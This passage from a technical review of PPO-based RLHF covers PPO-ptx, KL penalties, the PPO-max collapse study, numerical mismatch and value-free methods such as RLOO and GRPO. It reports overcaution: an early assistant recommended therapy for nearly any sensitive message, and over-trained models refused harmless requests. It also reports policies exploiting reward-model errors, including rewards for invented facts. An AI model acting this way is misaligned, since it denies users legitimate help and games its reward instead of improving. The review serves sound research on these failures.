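The remedy, PPO-ptx, continues ordinary language-model training during PPO. It adds a term to the objective that rewards the policy for assigning high probability to text *z* from GPT-3's original training data:

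$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\left[r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi(z)\big]$$

Here γ is the weight on the new term, not the discount in the advantage formula. The team set it to 27.8. In each step, they added the PPO gradient on a small batch of responses to γ times the gradient on pretraining text, then updated the policy. They used eight pretraining examples for each sampled response, which doubled the training time.

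PPO-ptx recovered all of the loss on SQuADv2 and most of it on DROP and translation, and it scored higher than GPT-3 on HellaSwag. Labellers liked its responses about as much as plain PPO's. With no examples in the prompt, however, the 175B model still scored only 15.2 on DROP, compared with GPT-3's 27.5. The supervised model had scored 15.8, so PPO may not have caused most of that decline.

Mixing in web text, as PPO-ptx does, also lowered scores on TruthfulQA compared with PPO alone. TruthfulQA asks questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions, and trained classifiers judge the answers. In the paper's basic question-and-answer format, the 1.3B GPT-3 gave true and informative answers 19% of the time. PPO raised this to 52%, and PPO-ptx raised it to 29%. At 175B the gap was much smaller, with 75% for PPO and 69% for PPO-ptx.

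Raising the KL coefficient, a simpler fix than adding the pretraining term, did not fully restore scores on SQuADv2 and DROP, and it sharply reduced the reward on held-out prompts. Ouyang and colleagues tried values up to 2.0, a hundred times their default, on the 1.3B model, with the original GPT-3 as the reference. The penalty probably fell short because it applies only to responses the policy writes to customer prompts. It doesn't measure how the policy handles a passage for translation, whereas the pretraining term draws on a broad sample of text.

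The KL penalty still helped. Labellers gave poor ratings to policies trained with its coefficient β at 0 or 2, and the best values were around 0.01 and 0.02.

### Anthropic's assistant

Labellers had ranked InstructGPT's training responses mainly by how helpful they were, and the resulting model would give advice on shoplifting. Anthropic wanted an assistant that was also harmless. Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers hold open-ended conversations with a model that offered two responses at each turn. Workers chose the better response when collecting data on helpfulness, but for harmlessness they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the *more* harmful response.

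Anthropic skipped supervised fine-tuning on human answers. PPO started from a model trained to respond as if it had been given a long prompt of example conversations. Anthropic trained policies and reward models at seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. It took 137,000 prompts from the comparison data and had a language model write 369,000 more.

Bai and colleagues used a KL coefficient (β) of 0.001, a twentieth of OpenAI's. Divergences were typically below 100 nats, so the penalty rarely lowered the reward by more than 0.1. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward gap of 0.1 means the higher-scoring response is preferred only 52.5% of the time. Bai and colleagues thought the penalty might be unnecessary, which is hard to reconcile with the poor ratings OpenAI got at β = 0. The right strength remained in dispute.

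An early version of Anthropic's assistant recommended therapy in response to almost any sensitive message. This happened because crowdworkers had identified harmful responses but had never picked out a thoughtful reply to a harmful request, so a stock refusal was enough to earn a high score. The policy became over-optimised for harmlessness while it could still improve on helpfulness. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed this.

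### Reward and the square root of KL

For much of each run, the reward rose roughly in a straight line when Bai and colleagues plotted it against the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point π₀:

$$\bar r(\pi) - \bar r(\pi_0) \approx c\,\sqrt{\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)}$$

where *r̄* is the average reward and *c* the slope of the line. Gaining twice as much reward therefore takes about four times the divergence.

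They explain this by looking at small changes to the policy. The divergence is zero at the start and can't be negative, so it is at a minimum there and grows with the square of a small change. Nobody had optimised the initial policy for reward, so reward is not at a turning point there and grows in proportion to the change. Suppose a policy gives two responses a probability of 50% each, and they score 1 and 0. Moving the better one to 60% raises the average reward by 0.1 at a divergence of 0.020 nats. Moving it to 70% raises the reward by 0.2, and the divergence becomes 0.082 nats, about four times as large.

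If that explanation is right, most of the training stayed within the range of small changes. Divergences of tens of nats do not look small, though they could be spread over up to 128 tokens in a response. Bai and colleagues conjectured that in this range PPO concentrates the model on responses it could already give, and that new skills would show up as a departure from the line. They also noted that the best-of-*n* results of Stiennon and colleagues follow a similar curve, so PPO may change the policy in much the same way as selecting among its original samples.

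When they trained policies of different sizes against the same reward model, the lines were roughly parallel, so a small policy's run might predict how much reward a large one would gain. However, the relation describes the reward model's score, which can keep rising after a policy's responses have stopped improving.

### Testing one reward model with another

To find out when a policy starts exploiting errors in its reward model, without collecting new human comparisons, Bai and colleagues split their data in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They trained policies against the first and used the second only to score the results. The two models' scores agreed closely up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the first model scored the policy higher than the second did, a sign that the policy was exploiting errors specific to the first model. Larger reward models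 were more robust to this than smaller ones.

The test misses any error that both reward models share, and the same crowdworkers had supplied both halves of the data. In a later comparison with human choices, the reward model predicted much more improvement in the policy during training than crowdworkers' preferences showed. Much of this gap arose because, during training, the policy added one reply to a dialogue that other models had written, whereas the models compared in the human tests wrote every turn. Later researchers studied overoptimisation more formally, with a known "true" reward.

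### Weekly retraining

Bai and colleagues attributed the reward model's errors at high scores to a lack of good responses in its training data. To fix this, they had crowdworkers talk to the best current policies, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and trained a new reward model and a new policy from scratch. They repeated this about once a week for five weeks and collected 22,000 comparisons. Unlike Ziegler and colleagues in 2019, they kept the reward model fixed within each PPO run. PPO makes a model's responses less varied, so they put several versions of the policy online at once to keep the data diverse.

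Crowdworkers clearly preferred the assistant trained on all this data to the earlier ones. However, it also had about 20% more comparisons and better settings, so the team ran a controlled test with two 52B policies. One used 44,000 comparisons of responses from the initial model. The other used the same number, split equally among responses from the initial model, best-of-*n* sampling (usually with *n* = 16) and the PPO policies. Crowdworkers preferred the second policy, so better responses in the comparison data helped even when the amount of data stayed the same. Because the second policy's data included both best-of-*n* and PPO responses, the test can't separate their effects.

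### How much of this was PPO

The weekly cycle doesn't depend on PPO in principle, because a team could collect responses from any improved policy, including one trained on its own best samples. Bai and colleagues came closest to testing an alternative when they had crowdworkers rate best-of-*n* responses from the 52B initial model. Ratings rose steadily from *n* = 1 to *n* = 64, and the final PPO assistants did about as well as best-of-64 or better. The team called this a very rough comparison because the best-of-*n* system used an earlier reward model and different data.

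Neither laboratory trained a second policy on the same prompts and reward model by a method other than PPO, so their human evaluations can't separate the effect of PPO from the effects of the comparisons and the reward model. The evaluations do show that PPO could train a general assistant at 52 and 175 billion parameters, although some of Anthropic's smaller models became unstable and the team had to cut their runs short.

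### Benchmark losses after 2022

Anthropic's results on standard benchmarks differ from OpenAI's. Anthropic's small models did considerably worse after PPO, but its 13B and 52B models improved on questions without worked examples and did about the same with them. Anthropic did this without mixing in pretraining text. Model size can't fully explain the difference, since OpenAI's 175B model got worse. The two teams mostly used different benchmarks, but both reported HellaSwag. Anthropic's large models improved on it without worked examples, while OpenAI's 175B PPO model got worse. Most of that drop was already present in OpenAI's supervised model, and Anthropic had no comparable supervised stage, which may explain part of the difference.

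Later studies confirmed the losses and found that they depended on how the training was done. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) reports that they grew as the reward rose. Of the remedies it compares, averaging the model's weights from before and after RLHF gave the best trade-off, and this method needs no pretraining data. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) reports that the size of the losses under PPO varied with the design of the reward.

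More recent work attributes less of the forgetting to reinforcement learning itself. *RL's Razor* (2025), a preprint by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, and *Retaining by Doing* (2025) supports this finding. The two papers disagree on whether KL divergence from the original model reliably predicts forgetting. Researchers were still proposing remedies in 2026, including a different choice of comparisons in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) and limits on the direction of each update in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026).

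## The PPO-max study of why training runs collapse

Researchers outside OpenAI and Anthropic often found that their PPO runs failed. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) ran plain PPO until it broke down, then tested the known fixes. They combined the ones that worked into a recipe called PPO-max.

The policy started as a 7-billion-parameter Chinese extension of LLaMA, Meta's openly available language model, with supervised fine-tuning on a million instructions. The team then trained it with PPO on 8,000 prompts that test harmlessness and 20,000 that ask for help. The policy sampled 128 responses at a time and trained on them in batches of 32. The learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁷ for the policy and 1.65 × 10⁻⁶ for the value model. To save time, the team ran most comparisons on a subset of the Chinese data and stopped each one once the pattern was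 clear. The results are therefore better evidence about stability than about how good a policy each remedy can eventually produce.

The reward models had flaws that a policy could exploit. Zheng and colleagues examined the test pairs on which the Chinese model's scores conflicted most with labellers' choices, and found that it had given higher scores to longer responses with invented facts. The English model gave low scores to responses that admitted a lack of information. In one case, a user wanted a recipe for kleicha, an Iraqi pastry, and the model scored a response that confidently called it a porridge above one that asked for more details.

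### What a collapse looks like

Under plain PPO, the average reward rose and the training loss converged smoothly, while people and OpenAI's GPT-4 judged that the responses were getting worse. Zheng and colleagues call this "pattern collapse". The policy comes to repeat a few patterns that the reward model scores too highly, which is a form of overoptimisation. The loss doesn't reveal the problem because PPO computes it from the same rewards, and it can converge even when those rewards are wrong.

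Three other measurements did reveal the problem without needing human labels. The KL divergence from the supervised model grew, the responses became longer, and their perplexity fell. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about each next token. It is e raised to the average negative log probability per token, so a perplexity of 4 corresponds to choosing among four equally likely tokens. Falling perplexity means that the policy is assigning higher probability to the tokens in its own responses, as one would expect if it were repeating a formula.

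Length and perplexity changed in similar ways early in all the runs, including those that stayed stable, so an early change in either is not enough to identify a collapse. The reward model perhaps gave higher scores to a certain style from the start. On held-out prompts, the distribution of rewards kept its shape while training was stable and grew a long tail after the collapse, as some responses received abnormally high scores.

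### Testing the remedies

Reward scaling divides each reward by the standard deviation of a running sum of past rewards, which keeps update sizes steadier. According to the main text, PPO training followed the same trajectory with or without scaling, but a figure caption lists scaling among the methods that helped, so the evidence for it is unclear.

Reward normalisation subtracts the average reward, divides by the standard deviation and then clips the result:

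$$\tilde r = \text{clip}\left(\frac{r - \bar r}{\sigma(r)},\, -\delta,\, \delta\right)$$

With δ at 0.3, a response that scores far above average gets no more reward than one slightly above it. If the scores followed a bell curve, about 76% of them would be clipped to one of the two limits. Such tight clipping removes the incentive to find responses with extreme scores, and it kept training stable for a while. But the monitoring measurements kept drifting, and Zheng and colleagues expected a longer run to collapse. Looser limits produced higher rewards later in training, but human judgements did not improve to match.

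Clipping the advantages had a similar effect, but the right limit was harder to find. Changes to the advantages also conflicted with clipping the value model's loss, so combining the two could backfire. The paper recommends controlling the rewards and leaving the advantages alone.

The per-token KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.05, worked best. It penalizes drift from the supervised model, whereas reward clipping only caps what the policy can gain from an extreme response. The penalty corrected the later part of the run, where the other methods began to fail. Responses improved while the divergence stayed close to zero. Larger coefficients held the policy closer to the supervised model but produced lower rewards.

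An entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading probability over more tokens, also gave lasting stability when the team tuned it well. It directly counters the fall in perplexity and needs no reference model. However, the policy can keep raising the bonus by becoming more random, so the team had to cap it. Changing the cap by only 10% made runs fail, and the team saw no clear advantage over the KL penalty to justify the risk.

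Zheng and colleagues also examined how old the training samples could be. PPO keeps recent responses in a buffer, and a larger buffer means older samples. As an extreme case, they fixed the old policy at the reference model for the whole run, which they considered equivalent to an infinite buffer. Training fluctuated only in its later stages. Adding the KL penalty made it steadier, but the final policy was worse. PPO-max uses a small buffer.

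PPO's clip on the probability ratio did not replace the need for the KL penalty, and changing the clip's range had little effect. This makes sense because the clip compares the policy with the version that generated the latest batch, so many small steps within the clip's range can still move the policy far from where it started. Gradient clipping, which shrinks an update when its overall size exceeds a limit, made no visible difference at any setting, but the team left it on as a precaution.

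Supervised fine-tuning before PPO was essential. When the team started PPO from the pretrained model, its language became much worse. Anthropic had done without human-written answers, but its starting policy already responded like an assistant. The value model's initialization mattered less, although pretraining it made early updates steadier.

### PPO-max and its results

PPO-max normalises and clips rewards using their running mean and variance, then subtracts the KL penalty. It initialises the value model from the reward model and trains it before updating the policy. It also clips gradients and the value loss, keeps the sample buffer small and adds a term for predicting pretraining text, as InstructGPT did. A run with this recipe stayed stable for 10,000 steps.

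Apart from the tests of initialisation, most of the experiments added a remedy to plain PPO, so they don't show which parts of PPO-max a developer could remove without harm.

On English harmlessness prompts, human raters preferred the PPO-trained model's response 62% of the time and the supervised model's 5% of the time, and rated the rest as ties. On helpfulness prompts, the figures were 44% and 30%. GPT-4's ratings showed a larger gain in helpfulness than the human ratings did. When GPT-4 compared each English model with ChatGPT on harmlessness, the supervised model lost 45% of the time and the PPO-trained model lost 24%. For the Chinese models, the figures were 37% and 29%.

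As with InstructGPT, the ratings can't separate the effect of PPO from the effect of the human comparisons. The Chinese model also got somewhat worse at C-Eval, a set of about 13,000 multiple-choice questions across 52 subjects, and mixing in pretraining text reduced the decline.

### How much the KL penalty matters

Zheng and colleagues call the KL penalty critical, whereas Bai and colleagues at Anthropic doubted that theirs was needed. Anthropic's coefficient was 0.001, a fiftieth of the one in the PPO-max study, so its penalty unsurprisingly had little effect. It is unclear why Anthropic's large models trained well with almost no penalty when Zheng's 7B model did not.

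The scale of the reward may be part of the answer, because the effect of a KL coefficient depends on it. If a developer divides the reward by σ and keeps the KL coefficient β the same, the objective becomes *r*/σ − β KL, which has the same best policy as *r* − σβ KL. With a σ of 2, a coefficient of 0.05 on the normalised reward acts like 0.10 on the raw reward.

Clipping the rewards further increases the relative weight of the divergence penalty. With normalised rewards clipped at ±0.3, a policy can gain at most 0.6 points by moving from the worst score to the best. At a coefficient of 0.05, the penalty for 12 nats of divergence cancels that gain. At Anthropic's coefficient, it took 1,000 nats to cancel a gain of one point in the raw score.

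*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) gives direct evidence that the KL coefficient needed to reach a given divergence depends on the reward. It reshapes the reward to level off once a response is good enough, then trains policies with PPO to reach the same KL divergences as with the raw reward. For helpfulness, the reshaped reward needed coefficients between 0.020 and 0.123, while the raw reward needed 0.081 to 0.222. The reshaped reward needed lower coefficients mainly because it levels off, which left the policy less to gain by moving further once its responses scored well.

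Run length could explain more of the difference. In the PPO-max experiments, several methods looked equally good at first and separated only later, so a team that stopped early might conclude it didn't need a penalty. Reward model size probably matters too, since Anthropic's larger reward models were harder to exploit. Neither team tried the other's settings, so these explanations remain untested.

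### Choosing the settings

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* reports in an appendix that the best learning rate for PPO on a model with 3 billion parameters was 10⁻⁶, twice the rate in the PPO-max study. Higher rates are common with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, for example, used 10⁻⁵ with LoRA. When training all the weights, it is sensible to start around 10⁻⁶ and lower the rate if the KL divergence climbs quickly.

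A batch of 512 worked best for the 3B model, while 128 and 2,048 both led to unstable training. But Zheng and colleagues trained stably while sampling only 128 responses at a time after adding the KL penalty, so the best batch size seems to depend on the other settings.

Two passes over each batch worked best for the 3B model, although many projects use four. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) points out that with a single update per batch, the probability ratio is always 1, so the clip never takes effect. Training collapsed in its experiments with this setup. InstructGPT made only one pass over each batch, but avoided this problem because that pass consisted of eight updates.

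The 3B experiments tested the KL coefficient in more than 20 runs. Between 0.3 and 0.05, lowering the coefficient raised the final reward, as theory predicts. Below 0.05, the model collapsed before it reached its best reward and ended up worse than at 0.05. The lowest coefficient that trains reliably is therefore a better target than the lowest possible one, and developers have to find it again for each reward model.

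Developers can also use Ziegler and colleagues' adaptive coefficient, which is adjusted during training to keep the divergence near a target. A high target can do harm, because the controller weakens the penalty whenever the policy's divergence is below it. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* used an adaptive penalty that started at 0.2.

The penalty can go into the reward or directly into the loss. In the reward, it passes through the advantage calculation, so each token is also partly penalised for the drift that follows it. Normalising the advantages then rescales the penalty along with the rest of the reward. In the loss, the penalty applies to each token separately and keeps its own weight, but it doesn't account for how one token leads to later ones. The results above all come from penalties in the reward, so they don't show which placement is better.

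The reward curve is a poor guide to when to stop training. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* kept the checkpoint with the highest average reward, but that rule would have picked a collapsed policy in Zheng and colleagues' plain PPO run. They suggest that the best policy comes some time before the collapse. A developer can save checkpoints regularly, track the KL divergence, length and perplexity, and have people or a strong model compare the responses when any of these starts to change quickly.

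A simple alternative is to limit the divergence. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (2025) tuned the penalty to keep the divergence below 6, because above that its model refused many more harmless requests. The right limit will differ between tasks.

Collapse can also look different from the pattern Zheng and colleagues described. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, the 3B model suddenly refused to answer or wrote incomplete sentences. Its responses became shorter, and the reward dropped. A sudden increase or decrease in response length is therefore a warning sign.

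The appendix describes running PPO with three random seeds, even with the final settings, and keeping the best model. It doesn't report how far the three runs differed. The best of three runs shows what PPO can achieve when it goes well, so a developer who can do only one run should expect a worse result. The spread can be wide, as Huang and colleagues had found when two of their four 1B runs failed.

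The value model's loss rose sharply before or during the 3B model's collapses. Changing the value model's learning rate didn't help much. The team had more success going back to the policy from three iterations before the failure, reinitialising the value model and training it alone for one iteration. Training usually collapsed again within 10 to 20 iterations, but by then the policy had reached a much higher reward.

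### When sampling and training software disagree

Some failures are unrelated to the quality of the reward. Modern projects typically generate responses with one program, built for speed, and compute gradients with another. Both load the same weights, but they give the same token slightly different probabilities because computers round numbers at each step of a calculation and the two programs carry out the steps in different orders.

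*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates this mismatch from the ordinary change in the policy with two ratios:

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{train}}(y_t;\theta)}{\pi_{\text{train}}(y_t;\theta_{\text{old}})}, \qquad k_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{train}}(y_t;\theta_{\text{old}})}{\pi_{\text{infer}}(y_t;\theta_{\text{old}})}$$

The first is the PPO ratio, whose probabilities both come from the training program. It starts at 1 however much the programs' probabilities differ, so PPO's clip can't detect this difference. The second ratio, *k*ₜ, measures it.

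The average gap is small, but large gaps on a few tokens can be enough to harm training. *LongCat-Next* (2026), a report on a multimodal model, describes tokens with a probability above 0.4 in the sampling program and as little as 0.01 in the training program. Such a token appears about 40 times as often as the training program's probabilities imply. The policy gradient treats samples as if they came from the policy being trained, so it gives the token about 40 times too much weight. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found gaps of up to 1.0, where one program gives a token a probability near 1 and the other gives it a probability near 0.

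One remedy, truncated importance sampling, multiplies each token's gradient by *k*ₜ, which would be 0.025 for the token above, and caps *k*ₜ when it is large. This accounts for the other program choosing each token, but not for it also generating the preceding text. A sequence-level correction uses the product of the ratios of all the tokens in a response. It is right on average but very noisy, because small differences compound. If each of 1,000 tokens had a ratio of 1.002, the product would be 7.4. The masked version discards a response when the product exceeds a limit.

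*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared these corrections with a change of number format. Most projects train in BF16, a 16-bit format that covers a wide range of values with little precision. The next number above 1 is about 1.0078 in BF16 and about 1.0010 in FP16, an older 16-bit format. Switching to FP16 made the mismatch over whole responses roughly 24 times smaller.

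For their main test, they used 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5B model solved between 20% and 80% of the time. Because the model could already solve each problem some of the time, a sound method should bring training accuracy close to 100%. They mostly used GRPO, a group-relative variant of PPO that replaces the value model with the average reward of several responses to the same prompt. Where the table shows two accuracies, each comes from a different software framework.

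| Method | Format | Highest training accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | BF16 | 73% and 84% | Collapsed early |
| GRPO with truncated token correction | BF16 | 82% and 88% | Collapsed later |
| GRPO with masked sequence correction | BF16 | 95% | Stable but slow |
| Basic policy gradient with sequence correction | FP16 | 99% | Stable |

With FP16, the differences between algorithms almost disappeared. Training in BF16 while sampling in a 32-bit format was also stable, but sampling took nearly three times as long. FP16 also closes a gap that corrections leave open. Corrections tune the model for the training program, but users receive responses from the sampling program. However, FP16 has a limited range, and values above about 65,000 overflow, which could cause trouble in very large models.

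These tests used verifiers on mathematics problems, so they don't measure how much the mismatch harms PPO with a learned reward. The same mismatch arises whenever PPO uses separate programs for sampling and training. But it builds up over a response, so it should affect a 48-token summary much less than a long chain of reasoning.

Researchers still dispute the root cause. Qi and colleagues blame numerical precision, but they also saw the mismatch between training and inference grow before each collapse. *Beyond Precision* (2026) argues that this growth is an optimisation failure tied to noisy gradients. It reports that lowering the learning rate when response length surges gives steadier training and better results than importance sampling. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the numerical part of the mismatch as roughly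 constant during training, and attributes the changing part to sampling with out-of-date weights. Both precision and the learning rate could matter, since small rounding differences may be harmless until the policy becomes unstable.

Other projects filter out the worst samples. The *LongCat-Next* team removed data where the two programs' probabilities for a token differed by more than a set amount, after other fixes had delayed the failure by only a few steps. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) filters both tokens and whole responses, and its gradient sizes were much less noisy than PPO's over about 5,000 steps. Filtering may remain necessary even if FP16 works well, because some developers train in less precise formats for speed. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that such training must tolerate a large mismatch.

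Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their subnetworks, are especially sensitive because a small rounding difference can send a token to a different subnetwork. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) reports that importance-sampling correction, clipping and Routing Replay, which reuses earlier routing choices, all made training more stable. Once training was stable, runs from the same base model reached similar performance.

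### Rounding errors in PPO's ratio

Low precision can also distort PPO's ratio within a single program. To get the ratio, PPO subtracts one log probability from another and raises e to the result. Near −10, BF16 can represent log probabilities only in steps of 0.0625. One step changes the ratio by about 6%, and three steps up raise it past the usual clip at 1.2. The error is smaller for more likely tokens because their log probabilities are closer to zero, where BF16's steps are finer.

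In *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*, Haque, Islam and Karray (2026) trained five models with 70 to 410 million parameters on three kinds of text. In BF16, probability ratios in the models below 200 million parameters could exceed a million during the first updates. Haque et al. attribute this to subtracting nearly equal numbers, but a ratio of a million requires log probabilities almost 14 nats apart. Rounding the two final values can't produce a gap that large, so something earlier in the calculation must have contributed.

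The remedy is to run the whole PPO stage in a 32-bit format, skip a small batch if the average ratio exceeds 5, and restore the previous weights if an update produces invalid numbers. On the 70M model, a run with all the fixes completed all 250 steps, while a run with neither the fixes nor a reference model failed on its first small batch. The test changed several things at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the number format.

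Haque and colleagues also found a less obvious failure. Some software combinations marked the LoRA weights as untrainable, so PPO sampled responses and computed losses as usual but never changed the policy.

With these problems fixed, all 15 combinations of model and text trained without collapsing. Only three scored significantly higher than the supervised model, and one scored significantly lower, even though the scores came from the reward model that PPO had trained against. The clear gains came where the supervised model already predicted its text well, with a perplexity below 20.

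## Removing or repairing PPO's value model

PPO's value model is a second large network to train, and its errors directly affect the advantages. In their survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) find that methods without a value model dominate current practice. An influential argument for removing the value model came from experiments with short responses and learned rewards. The argument for repairing it came later, from work on mathematics problems whose solutions can run to thousands of tokens.

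### The case for removal

In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argued that PPO is designed to handle noisy updates, which are mostly not a problem when fine-tuning language models. Researchers developed PPO on simulated robots and games, where the policy starts out random and the rewards that follow an action vary widely, making the updates noisy. The value model reduces this noise but adds bias. A language model that has been through supervised fine-tuning is far from random. In a Llama model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the most likely token had about 60% of the probability at each step after the first, and the top 16 tokens had more than 90%. Because so few tokens were likely at each step, Ahmadian and colleagues expected little noise in the updates.

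One experiment varied λ, which sets how far PPO relies on the value model's predictions instead of the reward that followed. The policy earned the highest reward at λ = 1, where the value model supplies only a baseline to subtract from the reward, and earned less at each lower setting. Removing PPO's clip also did no harm, because the clip affected less than 5% of the loss in an average batch.

Since the reward model scores only complete responses, they also tried treating the whole response as one action. The resulting update is REINFORCE, a method from 1992:

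$$\hat g = \mathbb{E}\big[(R(x,y) - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here *R* is the reward model's score minus the KL penalty for the whole response, and *b* is a baseline. The simplest baseline is the average of all rewards so far in training. This average ignores the prompt, so a poor response to an easy prompt can still score above it.

### Baselines from a group of responses

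REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) samples *k* responses to the same prompt and compares each one with the average of the others:

$$\hat A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = R_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j$$

GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, compares each response with the average of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$\hat A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_k)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_k)}$$

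Suppose that four responses to a prompt have rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. Under RLOO, the other three responses average 0.33 for the first response, so its advantage is 0.67. For the second response, the others average 0.67, so its advantage is −0.67. Under GRPO, the group's mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. (Software that uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by *k* − 1, gives 0.87 instead of 1.)

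RLOO's and GRPO's advantages for a single prompt differ only in scale, but GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the prompt's rewards changes which prompts count most. If a reward model had scored the same four responses 1.02, 1.00, 1.00 and 1.02, the first response's advantage would be 0.013 under RLOO but still +1 under GRPO. A difference of 0.02 between learned scores is probably noise, yet GRPO would train on it as strongly as on a difference of 1.

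RLOO and GRPO give every token in a response the same advantage. If a solution reasons correctly for nine steps and goes wrong at the tenth, training makes all ten steps less likely. The good steps also appear in successful solutions, so these errors partly cancel over many samples, but learning takes longer. Supervised fine-tuning on selected responses has a similar weakness because it also treats each response as a unit. Unlike that method, RLOO and GRPO also make poor responses less likely, as PPO does.

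### RLOO, PPO and RAFT on learned rewards

Ahmadian and colleagues trained models with about 7 billion parameters on Reddit summaries (TL;DR) and on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues (HH). Methods compared with each other used the same learned reward model. Their version of RAFT fine-tuned the policy on the highest-scoring of *k* fresh responses to each prompt. GPT-4 compared the trained models' responses with the reference summaries for TL;DR and with the preferred responses in the dataset for HH. The table gives the percentage of these comparisons each model won.

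| Method | Responses per prompt | TL;DR (Pythia) | HH (Pythia) | HH (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RAFT | 4 | 73.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 |
| RLOO | 2 | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RAFT | 2 | 72.1 | 37.7 | 58.4 |
| REINFORCE, running-average baseline | 1 | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Policy gradient with value model, λ = 1, no clip | 1 | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 1 | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |

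The value model was unnecessary here, but removing it accounts for little of RLOO's lead over PPO. The policy gradient in the second-to-last row still uses a value model, though only as a baseline, and replacing it with a running average gained only 0.3 to 3 points. Setting λ to 1 and dropping the clip gained 3 to 20 points over PPO, and using four responses per prompt with the leave-one-out baseline gained another 6 to 9.

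PPO's results on the Llama model look like a failed run. Its responses averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO with four samples, and a judge choosing the more helpful response is unlikely to favour such short ones. The PPO baseline for summarisation may also have been weak. Huang and colleagues' best PPO policy, a Pythia model of the same size, won nearly 80% of its summary comparisons, though with a different judge. The experiment supports RLOO as a simple method that works, but it's weak evidence that RLOO would beat a well-tuned PPO.

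The comparison with RAFT is fairer because both methods had the same number of samples. RLOO won all six pairings, and with two samples it matched or beat RAFT's reward with four. Some margins were small. The 0.8-point lead on the Llama model with four samples is well within the error expected with 1,000 test prompts.

Given two responses to a prompt, for example, RLOO raises the probability of the better one and lowers that of the worse one, in proportion to the difference between their rewards. RAFT trains on the better one at full strength even if the rewards are nearly equal, so a small scoring error can change which response it trains on. When the researchers added random noise to the rewards, RAFT's performance fell much further than RLOO's at the higher noise levels. With a stronger KL penalty, RAFT got less reward than RLOO and drifted further from the reference model.

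### Why plain PPO fails on long responses

Training on mathematics exposed problems that had mostly been hidden when models were trained to write short summaries. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason at length before answering. A verifier gave each correct answer +1 and each wrong one −1. Under plain PPO, the responses quickly became much shorter and accuracy fell. The verifier's reward did not depend on length, so Yuan and colleagues looked for the cause in the advantages.

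One cause was the usual practice of starting the value model as a copy of a reward model, whose outputs before the last token tend to be low. When PPO uses those outputs as predictions of the final reward, almost every token appears to be an improvement. Suppose the predictions rise from 0 by 0.01 per token over a 100-token response that earns a reward of 1. Each token's temporal-difference error is then 0.01. At λ = 0.95, these errors add up to an advantage of 0.20 for the first token but only 0.01 for the last, although no token did better than any other. Yuan and colleagues attribute the shortening to this bias in favour of early tokens.

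The other cause was the decay of the final reward. With λ = 0.95, the reward's weight in a token's advantage shrinks by 5% for each token between that token and the reward. *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up also from ByteDance, points out that after 100 tokens the weight is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006. The value model's training target has the same problem, because it is the old prediction plus the advantage. Early in a long response, the value model therefore learns almost entirely from its own predictions.

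### Repairing the value model

Yuan and colleagues called their repaired version value-calibrated PPO (VC-PPO). Before PPO begins, it trains the value model on responses from a frozen policy until the model's predictions fit the rewards for those responses. It also uses a different λ for each network. The value model uses λ = 1, so its target at every token is the reward that actually followed. The policy keeps λ = 0.95 to reduce noise. Early tokens still receive almost none of the final reward directly, but an accurate value model makes up for this. If it has learned that a certain step usually leads to a wrong answer, its prediction drops at that step, and the tokens there get a negative advantage.

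On problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, plain PPO scored 5.6%, GRPO 35.8% and VC-PPO 41.9%. With twice the limit, GRPO scored 38.9% and VC-PPO 48.8%. The improvement from 5.6% to 49.0% reported in the paper's introduction combines the effects of the repairs and the longer limit. VC-PPO's advantage over GRPO was mostly confined to mathematics. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GRPO scored 49.4% and VC-PPO 48.8%.

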